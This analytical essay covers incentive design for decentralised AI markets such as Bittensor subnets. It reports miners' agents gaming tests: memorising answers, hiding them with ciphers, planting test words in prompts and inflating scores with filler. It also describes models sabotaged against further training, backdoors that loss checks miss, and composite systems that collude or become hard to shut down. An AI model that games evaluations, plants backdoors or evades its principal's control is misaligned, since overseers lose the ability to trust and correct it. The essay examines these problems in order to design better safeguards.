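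*Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) studies participants who choose which of several pools to join. Even though their resources add up, proportional sharing is less resilient in this setting than Shapley sharing, whose equilibria survive when large participants can create Sybil identities.

### Owners who check their own work

A's owner can also register as a checker and approve A's drafts. In open networks that pay strangers for physical services, such as bandwidth or sensor data, people call this self-dealing.

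In *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*, Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025) prove that a payment rule alone generally can't prevent misreporting when one owner controls several identities. In their model, a source knows some fact about itself, such as a server's location, and can influence what observers measure. A payment rule can make the truth the source's strictly best report only if two different facts can never produce the same pattern of measurements. If the source runs some of the observers, this condition must hold for the remaining observers alone.

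Suppose A's owner runs every checker. The owner can then have them submit the same verdicts for a careful draft and a quick one. To encourage honesty, the rule must pay more for the claim "careful" than for the claim "quick" when the draft is careful, and less when it is quick. But identical verdicts make the payment for each claim the same in both cases, so the rule can't meet both requirements.

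The location example shows that the source may not need to run every observer to defeat the check. A server can seem farther away than it is by delaying its replies, but it can't seem nearer. Observers can therefore locate it only if they surround every place it might be. Three observers can locate a server inside the triangle they form, but if the server's owner runs one of them, the other two can't locate it.

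The proof assumes that the payment rule can use information about which observers belong to the source. A real principal usually lacks this information, so it is in a worse position. A truthful rule does exist if enough independent observers remain and the principal can identify them, but open entry does not guarantee these conditions. Milionis and colleagues conclude that networks must address self-dealing outside the payment rule, by restricting entry, making stronger trust assumptions, or both.

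The most practical assumption for a composite system is probably that the principal can trust a few checkers it runs itself. The principal has to pay for these checkers, and they must be able to judge the work without help from the other components.

### What the defences cost honest newcomers

Defences against Sybil identities make it harder to join under a new name, and honest newcomers also have new names.

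| Defence | How an attacker can still get through | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Pay it whenever an extra identity will earn more | Must earn the fee back before making a profit |
| Stake | Put up more money | Must tie up money, and has little influence without it |
| Verified identity | Use companies or other people as fronts | Gives up anonymity and depends on an authority's approval |
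| Penalty for similarity | Submit parts that don't resemble one another | May lose pay for using the same model as somebody else |
| Slowly earned reputation | Build up several identities patiently | Has little standing at first |

**Entry fees** have to be quite large to deter copying. In the copying example, a second identity earns A's owner an extra 10 per job. A fee of just over 10 per job would stop the copying but would also exclude any honest component that earns less than that. A one-time fee covering 100 jobs would have to exceed 1,000. B makes a profit of 20 per job when it gets its fair share, so it would need more than 50 jobs to earn the fee back.

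**Stake** is less of a burden if participants can withdraw it later. But if each identity requires a fixed deposit, an attacker can still have as many identities as it can afford, which is the problem of unequal resources that Douceur described. If influence depends on total stake instead, an owner gains nothing by splitting its stake among identities, but a skilled newcomer without money has little influence.

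Verified identity is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*. It requires a central authority to ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity, but the survey notes that Douceur offers no method for doing this. Checking company registrations wouldn't be enough, because one person can own several companies.

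**Penalties for similarity** have the most detailed evidence. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) group similar contributions and calculate Shapley values for the groups instead of the accounts. They tested this in a simulated market with eight training-data providers. The table shows an attacker's total payment as a multiple of what it would have earned honestly.

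| Attack | Plain Shapley | Grouping by similarity | Grouping by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies under several names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Different parts of one dataset under three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Grouping stopped the copying but not the splitting, because the parts of the dataset didn't resemble one another. Stopping the splitting required knowing who owned the accounts.

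Grouping accounts incorrectly can also help the attacker. Suppose an attacker has three accounts and the system wrongly puts them in a group with one honest newcomer. If the four accounts share the group's pay equally, the newcomer gets a quarter of it instead of half. When Burnat and Davidson set the rate of such errors to 40%, the attacker earned 2.46 times what it would have earned honestly, which was more than it earned with no defence. Dividing the pay according to each account's distinct contributions reduced the damage.

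The right similarity threshold also varied with the kind of work. A strict threshold worked for images but missed altered copies of text, so a principal would have to set it separately for each. This is a serious problem for composite systems, where many honest owners may rent the same model and produce similar answers.

*Rethinking Collaborative Trust for Verifiably Decentralized Blockchain Systems* proposes **slowly earned reputation** and a modified Shapley value for participants that work with a varied set of partners. Each participant earns an importance score that it can't easily transfer to another account. This is meant to let participants with little stake compete by finding partners, but the paper acknowledges that Sybil identities could flood the place where participants look for partners.

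For most principals, verified identity seems to be the best of these defences. It addresses both copying and splitting, and it doesn't favour rich owners as much as fees and stakes do. But it means giving up a market that anyone can enter without a central authority's approval.

### The Lemon Market

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested how well language models cope with a Sybil attack when they spend their own money. In their Lemon Market, twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. A single deceiver controlled zero, three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised cars worth about $5,000 as much better ones.

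Buyers could see up to five listings at a time. After a purchase, they learned the car's true quality and could rate the seller. When one of the deceiver's identities fell below a reputation of 0.3, the deceiver replaced it with a new identity that started at 0.8. All the sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

| Sellers run by the deceiver | Deceiver's share of revenue | Bids per round |
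|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | under 5% | about 10 |
| 9 of 12 | 10% to 17% | about 6 |

The deceiver ran three-quarters of the sellers but took at most 17% of the revenue, so buyers avoided most of the fraud. The fall in trade may be the greater harm. Karten and colleagues attribute it to buyers rejecting suspicious listings, but the drop from nine honest sellers to three probably explains part of it.

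The results come from only three runs per setting. The deceiver used a simple strategy of selling bad cars from the start, whereas a more patient deceiver could have built up its reputations with good cars first. Unlike many principals, the buyers always found out what they had bought.

Telling Gemini buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller's reputation reduced the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30% in a market with six Sybil sellers, without much loss of trade. Karten and colleagues also trained a smaller model as a buyer. Training raised its detection rate from 88% to 92%, but its rate of buying from honest sellers stayed between 17% and 33% throughout. Honest newcomers would probably suffer most from such caution, because they start with the same reputation as the deceiver's replacement identities.

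## Gaming the measure of contribution

Even if the principal verifies every owner's identity, it still pays them according to measured contribution. A's owner may be a registered company that colludes with nobody, yet the cheapest way for it to raise A's measured contribution may do nothing for the user.

People often sum up this problem with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a principal notices that drafts with more sources tend to be more accurate, because careful research turns up more sources. If the principal starts paying A for each source, A's owner has a reason to add twenty irrelevant ones, and the number of sources is no longer a good measure of accuracy.

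### Two tasks, one of them measured

In 1991 Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, paying for measured performance can do harm even if the measure is accurate and nobody cheats.

Suppose A's owner divides its effort between accuracy, *x*, which the principal can test, and privacy, *y*, which it can't. The principal pays *w* per unit of accuracy. The owner also gets a benefit *b* from each unit of privacy, perhaps because it fears a lawsuit. Its profit is

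profit = *wx* + *by* − ½*x*² − ½*y*² − *kxy*

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the last. The final term connects the two tasks. If *k* is positive, work on one task raises the cost of work on the other, for example because both need the same engineer's time. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls this substitutability. It calls the opposite case, where work on one task lowers the cost of the other, complementarity.

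The owner stops adding effort when one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. For the two tasks, this means *w* = *x* + *ky* and *b* = *y* + *kx*. Solving these equations gives

*x* = (*w* − *kb*) / (1 − *k*²)  *y* = (*b* − *kw*) / (1 − *k*²)

When *k* is positive, raising the pay for accuracy therefore lowers the effort on privacy. The table uses *b* = 6 and *k* = 0.5. It assumes the answer is worth 5*xy* to the principal, so an accurate answer that exposes the user's files is worth nothing.

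| Pay per unit of accuracy | Accuracy | Privacy | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| 7.5 | 6 | 3 | 90 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 80 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A principal that looked only at test scores would see accuracy triple from the first row to the last. Principals should therefore pay less for a measured task when it competes with important unmeasured ones. In some cases they should pay a flat fee, although flat fees bring back the hidden-action problem.

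The harm depends on *k* and *b*. If the tasks don't affect each other's cost, paying for accuracy doesn't affect privacy, and if they are complements, it improves both. *b* is small for an anonymous owner that can return under a new name, because it has little to fear from a lawsuit or a bad reputation. If *b* is zero and the tasks are not complements, the owner does no privacy work, however much it is paid for accuracy.

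*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the result to AI systems, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, but its designer thinks of them as one. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also treats the AI agent itself as the party that optimises.

Many safety properties are hard to measure because they concern rare events. If a solver leaks a user's file once in 10,000 jobs, it has about a 95% chance of completing a 500-question test without a leak. Others concern behaviour that a component shows only when nobody is testing it. A principal should probably add a privacy test to the payment rule, but the same problem remains for whatever the new test leaves out.

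### What miners did with the tests

Open AI networks have produced many real cases of gaming. Most of the evidence comes from the teams that run the networks, who know their systems well but have an interest in reporting that their fixes worked.

The crudest trick is to memorise the test. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes a Bittensor subnet that paid for the best AI shopping agent. Within weeks, agents that didn't shop dominated the rankings. They matched each question to a stored product number, gave one word as their reasoning, and scored over 90%. When the team learned to spot answers stored as plain text, some miners disguised them with a simple cipher. Others planted words from the test in their agents' prompts to bias the results.

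The team now uses the public problems only for a qualifying round. Agents that pass compete on problems nobody has seen, and the best one gets paid. A separate language model also reads each agent's reasoning and lowers the agent's score if the reasoning is scant or looks fake. Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that qualified with good scores also did well on the hidden problems.

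Hidden problems are a better fix than having a language model judge the agents' reasoning, because miners can game that measure too, by training agents to produce reasoning that convinces the model. But each hidden problem works only once, because competitors learn it as soon as the subnet uses it. Someone has to keep writing new ones without leaking them.

The subnet Distil, which pays miners to compress a large "teacher" model into a smaller one, has been through a longer series of repairs. Under an early version of its rules, unarbos' *Distil* paid the whole reward to the miner whose model came closest to the teacher's probabilities for each next word. In April 2026 the team caught a model that scored well on this measure by imitating filler such as "wait, let me reconsider". It could respond to "Hi" with thousands of words of this filler, and it did worse on every reasoning test than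 the small model the miner had started from.

The team added tests of ability, but the same questions came up every round. Miners' scores rose while their results on outside benchmarks stayed flat. In May 2026 unarbos switched to 11 tests whose questions a program generates afresh each round, using an unpredictable number from the blockchain. The payment rule also changed to

score = 0.75 × (average of the three lowest test results) + 0.25 × (weighted average of all results)

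Suppose there are 13 equally weighted tests. A model that gets 0.9 on ten of them and 0 on the other three averages 0.69 but scores only 0.17 under this rule. A model that gets 0.5 on every test scores 0.5 and wins. The rule is a sensible response to the multitask problem because neglecting any measured task sharply lowers the score, but it gives miners no reason to work on qualities that aren't tested.

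Memorisation was still a problem on other subnets in the summer of 2026. A miner's notes, *Affine SN120 mining harness* (2026), record that on 6 August a validator closed one route for memorising test items, and that two days later the pool grew from 9,871 to 18,384 items. The notes also describe a trial that takes few resources and predicts most of the variation in official results, so miners can discard weak candidates privately. This breaks no rule, but it selects models for their expected score. Established AI companies face similar temptations. *Leaderboard Incentives* models public benchmarks as a game in which developers can spend resources to inflate their scores.

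### Copies, hoards and sabotaged models

When miners have to publish their models, anyone can download the best one, change it slightly and submit it. To deter this, Bittensor's Subnet 9 let a new model beat an older one only if its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was at least 0.5% lower (Macrocosmos, *LLM pretraining*, 2024). Distil originally required 1% and also compared models' outputs to find disguised copies.

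This threshold created a new problem on Subnet 9, where the best model earned over 95% of the pay. The top miner had no reason to publish a better model until another miner overtook it. Its best strategy was to keep improved models in reserve and release them one at a time. Macrocosmos called this a design flaw and planned a threshold that would shrink over time.

Miners could also sabotage their own models. The subnet was meant to get them to build on one another's work, but the owner of the best model wanted to stay ahead. Macrocosmos describes two ways to rescale a model's parameters so that it still predicts text almost as well but breaks or stops learning when somebody tries to train it further. The payment rule measured how well a model predicted text, not whether another miner could train it further. The team responded with monitoring and deliberate attacks on its own system.

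In 2025 the same organisation replaced the competition. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes the new design, in which each miner trains part of one shared model and earns a fixed amount per unit of completed work. Validators secretly pick a miner, repeat some of its calculations and compare the results. Because the model is shared, no miner has a better one to hoard, and a miner can't safely skip work because it doesn't know when a validator is checking its work.

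A validator can only check work that follows a prescribed procedure, so miners can't use better methods. The system therefore loses the benefit of the miners' own knowledge, which is one of the main attractions of a market. Quinque and colleagues also designed a payment measure based on Shapley values, but left it out of the first release.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Gauntlet is designed to pay miners for results without prescribing how they achieve them. It is probably the strongest live test of the market proposal so far, because strangers used it to train a fairly large model together.

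In this kind of training, each computer processes different text and calculates how the shared model's parameters should change. The system then combines these changes into one update. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, which lets anyone on the internet submit a change and get paid for it. Gauntlet ran on Bittensor's Subnet 3, then called Templar.

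A validator first runs fast filters on many miners to check that each uploaded its change on time and in the right format. Each miner must also send a tiny sample of its copy of the model, which shows whether the copy is up to date. Every failure multiplies part of the miner's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce that part by about three-quarters.

The main test needs more computing power, so the validator applies it to only a few randomly chosen miners per round. Let θ be the current model, Δ the miner's change, and *L* the loss on a random sample of text *D*. The validator calculates

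loss score = *L*(θ, *D*) − *L*(θ − βΔ, *D*)

where β shrinks the change to make the result less noisy. The score is positive if the change makes the model better at predicting the sample.

Because the validator tests each change alone, two identical changes both get full credit, just as solvers A and B would. A miner could therefore copy somebody else's change, or submit its own under several names. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each miner its own portion of the training text and compares the loss score on that portion with the score on random text. It keeps a running average:

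μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (+1 if the assigned text improved more, −1 if it improved less)

where γ is between 0 and 1 and determines how slowly the average changes. An honest miner's μ should rise above zero, because training helps most on the text a miner trained on. A copier's comparisons should come out positive about as often as negative, leaving μ near zero. The formula counts only which text improved more, and not by how much. A miner might therefore pass by copying a good change and adding a little training on its own text, if it had time before the deadline.

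Raw loss scores varied widely from round to round, even when a miner's behavior stayed the same. Rankings within a round were more reliable, so Gauntlet converts them into a rating for each miner, much as a games league rates its players. It multiplies this rating by μ, subtracts the lowest miner's result from every miner's, and divides the pay in proportion to the square of what remains. Three miners with results of 10, 20 and 30 would get 0%, 20% and 80%.

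As with pay for computing power, squaring favours one strong miner over ten weak ones. When the system updates the model, it uses only the top miners' changes, weights them equally and rescales them so that nobody can dominate by submitting an enormous change.

### From 1.2 billion parameters to 72 billion

The first complete run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, each using the changes from the top 15 miners. The validators could fully test only five miners per round. The model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, as did a model that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally for the same number of rounds. On two other tests, the two models scored within half a point of each other.

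The comparison is fair per round but not per token (a word or piece of a word). The conventional model used about 120 billion tokens, while the miners used between 100 and 200 billion. The miners' model learned faster than the conventional one for the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the payments encouraged miners to process more text or improve their settings, which seems plausible.

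*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of the larger run, which started on 12 September 2025. The run trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Miners trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed changes to the model over ordinary internet connections.

Each miner needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, far more computing power than a home computer has. On average, 24.4 miners were active at a time and 16.9 had their changes included, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different accounts contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because accounts can change owners. But one owner can run several accounts, so the number of independent owners may have been smaller.

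The table compares the model with two models trained in conventional data centres and with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet by approved participants. Scores are percentages.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
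| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B is about as good as the two centrally trained models, though it was trained on less text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training methods, so the table can't show how much training on an open network raised or lowered quality.

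These standards are also old, since LLaMA-2 came out in 2023. The chat version of Covenant-72B scores 26.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems that the best models could solve almost all of by 2025. Covenant-72B is far below current models, and the run doesn't show that strangers could train a model at the current level.

### How much was payment and how much was filtering?

Covenant's developers bought useful work from people they had not vetted. The contributing miners must have supplied an average of at least 135 expensive processors at a time. The payments presumably attracted most of these miners, and they also gave miners a reason to keep their machines fast and reliable.

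The quality of the model depended at least as much on filtering. The system left out an average of 7.5 of the 24.4 active miners per round. If participation had been steady, the limit of 20 would explain about 4.4 of these, which suggests that the checks rejected around three more. Payment alone would not have protected the model from harmful changes, because a miner can submit one by accident and an attacker may not care about losing a day's pay.

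We can't precisely separate the effects of the filter and the payments, because nobody has run the same training with only one of them. But the filter could do much of its job with unpaid volunteers, whereas payments without a filter would have let any miner damage the model.

The filter also relied on a party that the others had to trust. In the first run, the validator with the most stake chose which miners' changes to include and supplied the official copy of the model. Other validators helped set the pay, with the usual incentive problems of validators. *Checkpoint-One*, Covenant AI's progress report on the 72-billion run, says that this validator sometimes ran out of memory, which could put miners out of sync with the shared model.

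The developers intervened in other ways too. They could not measure exactly how much text each miner processed, so they shortened the time allowed per round when miners became faster. They revised the rewards when miners fell out of sync, and lowered one of the learning rates when progress slowed. They also chose the model's design and its training text, and trained the chat version themselves afterwards. The market supplied computing power and some local engineering, but the developers directed the project quite firmly.

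### What the loss score can't detect

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger. Random samples of web text almost never contain the trigger, so a backdoor has almost no effect on the loss score. Ordinary benchmarks would probably miss it for the same reason. An attacker could therefore do its assigned work properly, mix in some poisoned examples, and still collect its pay.

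*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) shows that a single participant can do this in a related setting. Several organisations jointly adapted a language model by exchanging small add-on modules with their neighbours. One participant poisoned its module, and its neighbours' models learned to refuse requests containing the trigger, although they had never seen a poisoned example. The attack succeeded 48% to 63% of the time.

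Their defence has each participant compare how incoming modules behave with how its own behave before accepting them. This reduced the attack's success rate to at most 2.2%, without anyone needing to know the trigger. The result is encouraging, and the filter doesn't depend on payments. However, small modules are much easier to compare than changes to a 72-billion-parameter model, and it is unclear how well either the attack or the defence would carry over to a model that large.

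Lidin and colleagues concede that Gauntlet remains vulnerable to malicious miners it fails to detect, and to a single bad change that arrives before the system can downgrade its sender. Rescaling the changes limits the damage from one miner but offers much less protection against an attacker with the money to run several. Updates had 16.9 contributors on average, so an attacker that held nine places would have supplied more than half of a typical update. At eight processors per miner, the attacker would have needed 72, which many companies could afford to rent, and the network would have paid the attacker for using them.

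Covenant-72B may well contain no backdoor, but its successful training run isn't evidence either way. A model with a well-hidden backdoor would have had the same loss curve and much the same benchmark scores.

### The run that replaced it

Covenant AI left Bittensor after the run, and another team rebuilt Subnet 3 as Teutonic in April 2026. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* (2026) quotes Teutonic's founder promising to train a trillion-parameter model, but the model Teutonic completed in August has 8.6 billion parameters.

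It nevertheless scored higher than Covenant-72B on 10 of 11 benchmarks, averaging 62.3% against 57.6%, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. That is impressive for a model about an eighth of the size, but nobody has reproduced the scores independently. The publishers also haven't documented any check for test questions in the training data, which matters because miners can train on whatever they like.

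Teutonic abandoned Gauntlet's method of combining many miners' changes. Miners instead submitted complete models, as on the old Subnet 9. A challenger replaced the current best model if its loss on the same text was lower by at least a small margin, with high statistical confidence. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests in 70 days.

The best model was the 191st king. The last dozen kings had each beaten a predecessor on loss, so by then a lower measured loss apparently no longer meant a better model. This is only a hint of Goodhart's law, because dendriteholdings does not explain how it chose the best model and the test data changed during the competition.

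Hidden behaviour is a greater worry under this design because a Teutonic king supplies every parameter of the model, whereas a miner in the Covenant run supplied about 6% of a typical update. Later miners start from the king's model and may unknowingly inherit a backdoor, so any of the 190 earlier kings could have planted one that is still in the final version. The publishers document no safety training for the model and advise anyone who deploys it to add their own tests, access controls and human oversight.

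## Who can steer or stop the composite system

Strangers can train a model, as Teutonic's miners did. If a user finds a backdoor in such a model, somebody has to take the model out of use, however well it scores on benchmarks, exclude the miner who planted the backdoor, and change the tests. They may also have to stop the network while they do this. A composite system is controllable only if its principal can do all of these things, and a payment rule that attracts good work doesn't give the principal that power.

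### The levers and who holds them

A market offers a lever for each of these tasks, but the principal may not be the one holding it.

| Task | Lever | Who holds it if the principal runs the market | Who holds it on Bittensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the objective | Scoring rule and budget | The principal | A subnet's owner sets the tests, and investors determine its share of new tokens |
| Exclude a component | Admission | The principal | Validators, through low scores |
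| Correct an output | A check before release | The principal | Whoever uses the output |
| Stop everything | Halt | The principal, for work on its own machines | Whoever can change the network's software, although miners keep their own machines |

An owner can easily change a system's objective. Numerai owns its tournament, so it has been able to change the payment rule six times since 2020 despite objections from some participants. Controlling the budget is less effective on a network like Bittensor, where newly minted tokens pay for most of the work and customers supply only about 4% of the money. If all the customers left, investors might sell their tokens and reduce everyone's pay, but this would be a slow and uncertain way to stop the network.

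**Excluding a component** works only if its owner can't return under another name. **Correcting an output** is the task for which payments are least effective. The principal can take a component's stake after a bad answer, but that doesn't retract the answer, and nobody can recall a published model that others have already copied. The principal therefore needs to check outputs before they take effect. **Stopping everything** means stopping payments and all work, including work that components have passed on to others.

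### Does a market have goals of its own?

If a composite system had a single goal, the principal could at least try to find out what it was. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that a market generally has no such goal, even if every trader in it does. A market's choices depend partly on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which prices don't reveal. So although nobody can drain money from an efficient market through a circular series of trades, this doesn't show that the market maximises a utility function (a consistent ranking of outcomes), as people often infer.

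Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* illustrates this with two traders. Alice's utility is log *p* + ½ log *m*, where *p* is her stock of peppers and *m* her stock of mushrooms. Bob's is ½ log *p* + log *m*, so he cares more about mushrooms. An outsider offers the market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. (The dialogue's own figures contain a slip in the calculus, so the ones here are new.)

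| Who owns nearly everything | Peppers and mushrooms | Utility before | Utility after | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 120,000 and 20,000 | 7.23 | 7.26 | Accepts |
| Bob | 30,000 and 20,000 | 6.54 | 6.48 | Refuses |

In both cases the market price is 3 peppers per mushroom, so an observer who sees only the price can't predict the response. A principal faces the same difficulty because its payments make some owners richer than others, which may change how the composite responds to the next instruction.

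Wentworth compares such a system to a committee in which every member has a veto, so a change passes only if it leaves no member worse off.

Soares replies that capable traders would combine offers they would veto separately. Suppose the market makes two offers. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice would veto the first offer alone, and Bob would veto the second. But if they accept both and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each gains one pepper overall. Soares expects intelligent agents to find such deals, so that together they act much like a single agent.

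Wentworth came to agree. Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) describes two people choosing a pizza, each with a veto:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. They can sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that anchovy is as likely as before, the only effect is that pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom pizzas. Shifting 10 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni raises each person's average utility by 0.1. They have a reason to sign more contracts until no such gains remain, and then they behave as if they had one utility function.

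The argument is informal, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. It depends on contracts that everyone will honour, fairly similar beliefs about future offers, and bargaining that doesn't break down. Soares concedes that many existing systems pass up such gains, and markets of current language models probably do too.

The side deals that would unify a market are worrying for a principal because they closely resemble collusion. The components would agree on a joint goal that suits them, without the principal being party to the agreement. Successful defences against collusion should also prevent some of this merging. The composite would then still act like a committee, which is less likely to pursue a plan of its own but may also be hard to steer.

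Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to address the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful agent that doesn't resist being switched off. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that this won't work unless somebody finds a way around their argument that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. A principal therefore shouldn't assume that a composite will be easy to stop just because it has no single goal today.

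### Who loses when the rules change

Components can resist a change without sharing a goal. Each owner only has to notice that it earns more under the present rules. In the running example, VCG pays A 15 and C 30. Suppose the principal wants to replace VCG with a posted price of 20 each.

| | Under VCG | Posted prices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| C's profit | 25 | 15 | −10 |
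| Principal keeps | 45 | 50 | +5 |

C's owner loses 10 per job, so over 100 jobs it would spend up to 1,000 to keep the old rule. The principal and A's owner could offer to compensate it, but they gain exactly 10 per job between them, so full compensation would leave them with nothing. The same is true of any change that only redistributes money, and such a change will fail if C's owner has a veto. A change that makes the system more valuable has a better chance, because the winners can compensate the losers and still gain.

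In June 2026, Bittensor had a public dispute over Root Reborn, a proposal that would have let validators choose which subnets' tokens to buy with their stakers' earnings. The TAO Daily's *Yuma Weighs In on Root Reborn's Design* reports that Yuma Group, a validator with more than 800,000 TAO (the network's main token) staked, opposed it. Yuma argued that validators could steer money to subnets they had invested in, or accept secret payments for doing so. It also warned that validators would copy one another and drive fees towards zero.

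Yuma earns such fees, so it has an interest in the outcome. But it opposed a rule that would have given validators more power, and its warnings about self-dealing are reasonable. A principal can't dismiss an objection just because the objector profits from the current rules. Yuma also complained about repeated unexpected, last-minute proposals, and asked for a published roadmap and proper testing. Quick rule changes increase the control of whoever makes them, but they make it riskier for everyone else to invest in the system.

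### The Covenant dispute

Covenant AI, Bittensor's most prominent developer, which ran the 72-billion-parameter training run, announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving over who controlled the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "a lie". Dare accused Jacob Steeves, one of the network's founders, of punishing Covenant. Steeves answered the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

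| Dare's charge | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| He suspended the flow of new tokens to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so. He sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they weren't running |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the power |
| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure on his own authority | He doesn't know what this refers to |
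| He timed large token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

The two accounts of the token flow are partly compatible. A subnet's share of new tokens depends on how much investors buy and sell, so Steeves's sales would have reduced Covenant's income even if he had no special power to suspend it. Any large investor could reduce a subnet's income in the same way. The Block gives no figure for how much the income fell, and if the sales were as small as Steeves says, the drop may have been small too. His motive is also in dispute.

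Dare's broader charge was that Steeves controlled the "triumvirate", the three keyholders who approve changes to the network's software, and made changes whenever he liked. Steeves's post did not address this. Bittensor's *Governance* confirms that control is centralised. All three keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation and authorise every software upgrade and protocol change, and token holders have no on-chain vote. Another version of the documentation calls this a "centralized model" that was useful for getting the network started. Neither document shows that Steeves personally controls the keys.

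An earlier version of Bittensor's documentation described a stronger check. To pass a proposal, an attacker would have needed to both compromise a member of the triumvirate and control most of the seats in an elected Senate. By 2026 the Senate vote was a legacy feature.

Covenant had some power of its own because it could leave. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, which cut the value of everyone's pay by about 15%. BlockEden's *Bittensor's Conviction Test* (2026), a blockchain company's blog post, says that Dare sold about 37,000 TAO, worth some $10.2 million, when leaving. Some users criticised Covenant for leaving without warning its community. The people who used the subnets' output seem never to have had a formal say.

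#### What has changed since

Bittensor was already redesigning its governance before the dispute. The TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* describes months of debate over a replacement for the three-key system.

Steeves proposed the first new means of control in response to Covenant's exit. It would tie ownership of a subnet to locked tokens, so that investors could see in advance if an owner was preparing to leave. BlockEden's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) describes the resulting scheme, in which anyone can challenge for ownership of a subnet by locking up its tokens for a long period, which builds up a score called conviction. The TAO Daily had reported the launch by 13 May. According to its article *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, takeovers would become possible at 10% conviction in subnets more than a year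 old, but only after the keyholders switched the feature on.

Conviction lets people who lock up tokens replace a bad owner without appealing to the foundation, but a few wallets hold most of the stake in many subnets.

The larger reform would send each proposal to the triumvirate and then to two review bodies of 16 members each. One would seat the validators with the most stake, and the other the owners of the highest-priced subnets that are at least six months old. Neither reserves seats for miners or users. One draft of Bittensor's *Governance* gave 24 June 2026 as the launch date, but its *Governance Plan*, updated on 3 August, says the system was not yet running on the main network. It adds that the review stage will not check the triumvirate until the review bodies have members.

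### Trusting whoever holds the switch

Dare's complaint was that a few people had too much power over the network. A principal might instead worry that nobody has enough power to control it. The TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* gives the project's eventual goal as a chain that is "harder to shut down, harder to control". This would protect participants from a domineering founder, but it would also protect a harmful system from anyone trying to stop it. Keeping the composite stoppable may therefore require giving some party the power to stop it, and that party would have to be trustworthy.

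Sharing control of the switch among several people helps somewhat. Suppose three people hold keys. Each has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse the switch and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable in an emergency.

| Keys needed | Chance that keyholders can misuse the switch | Chance that nobody can use it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
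| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

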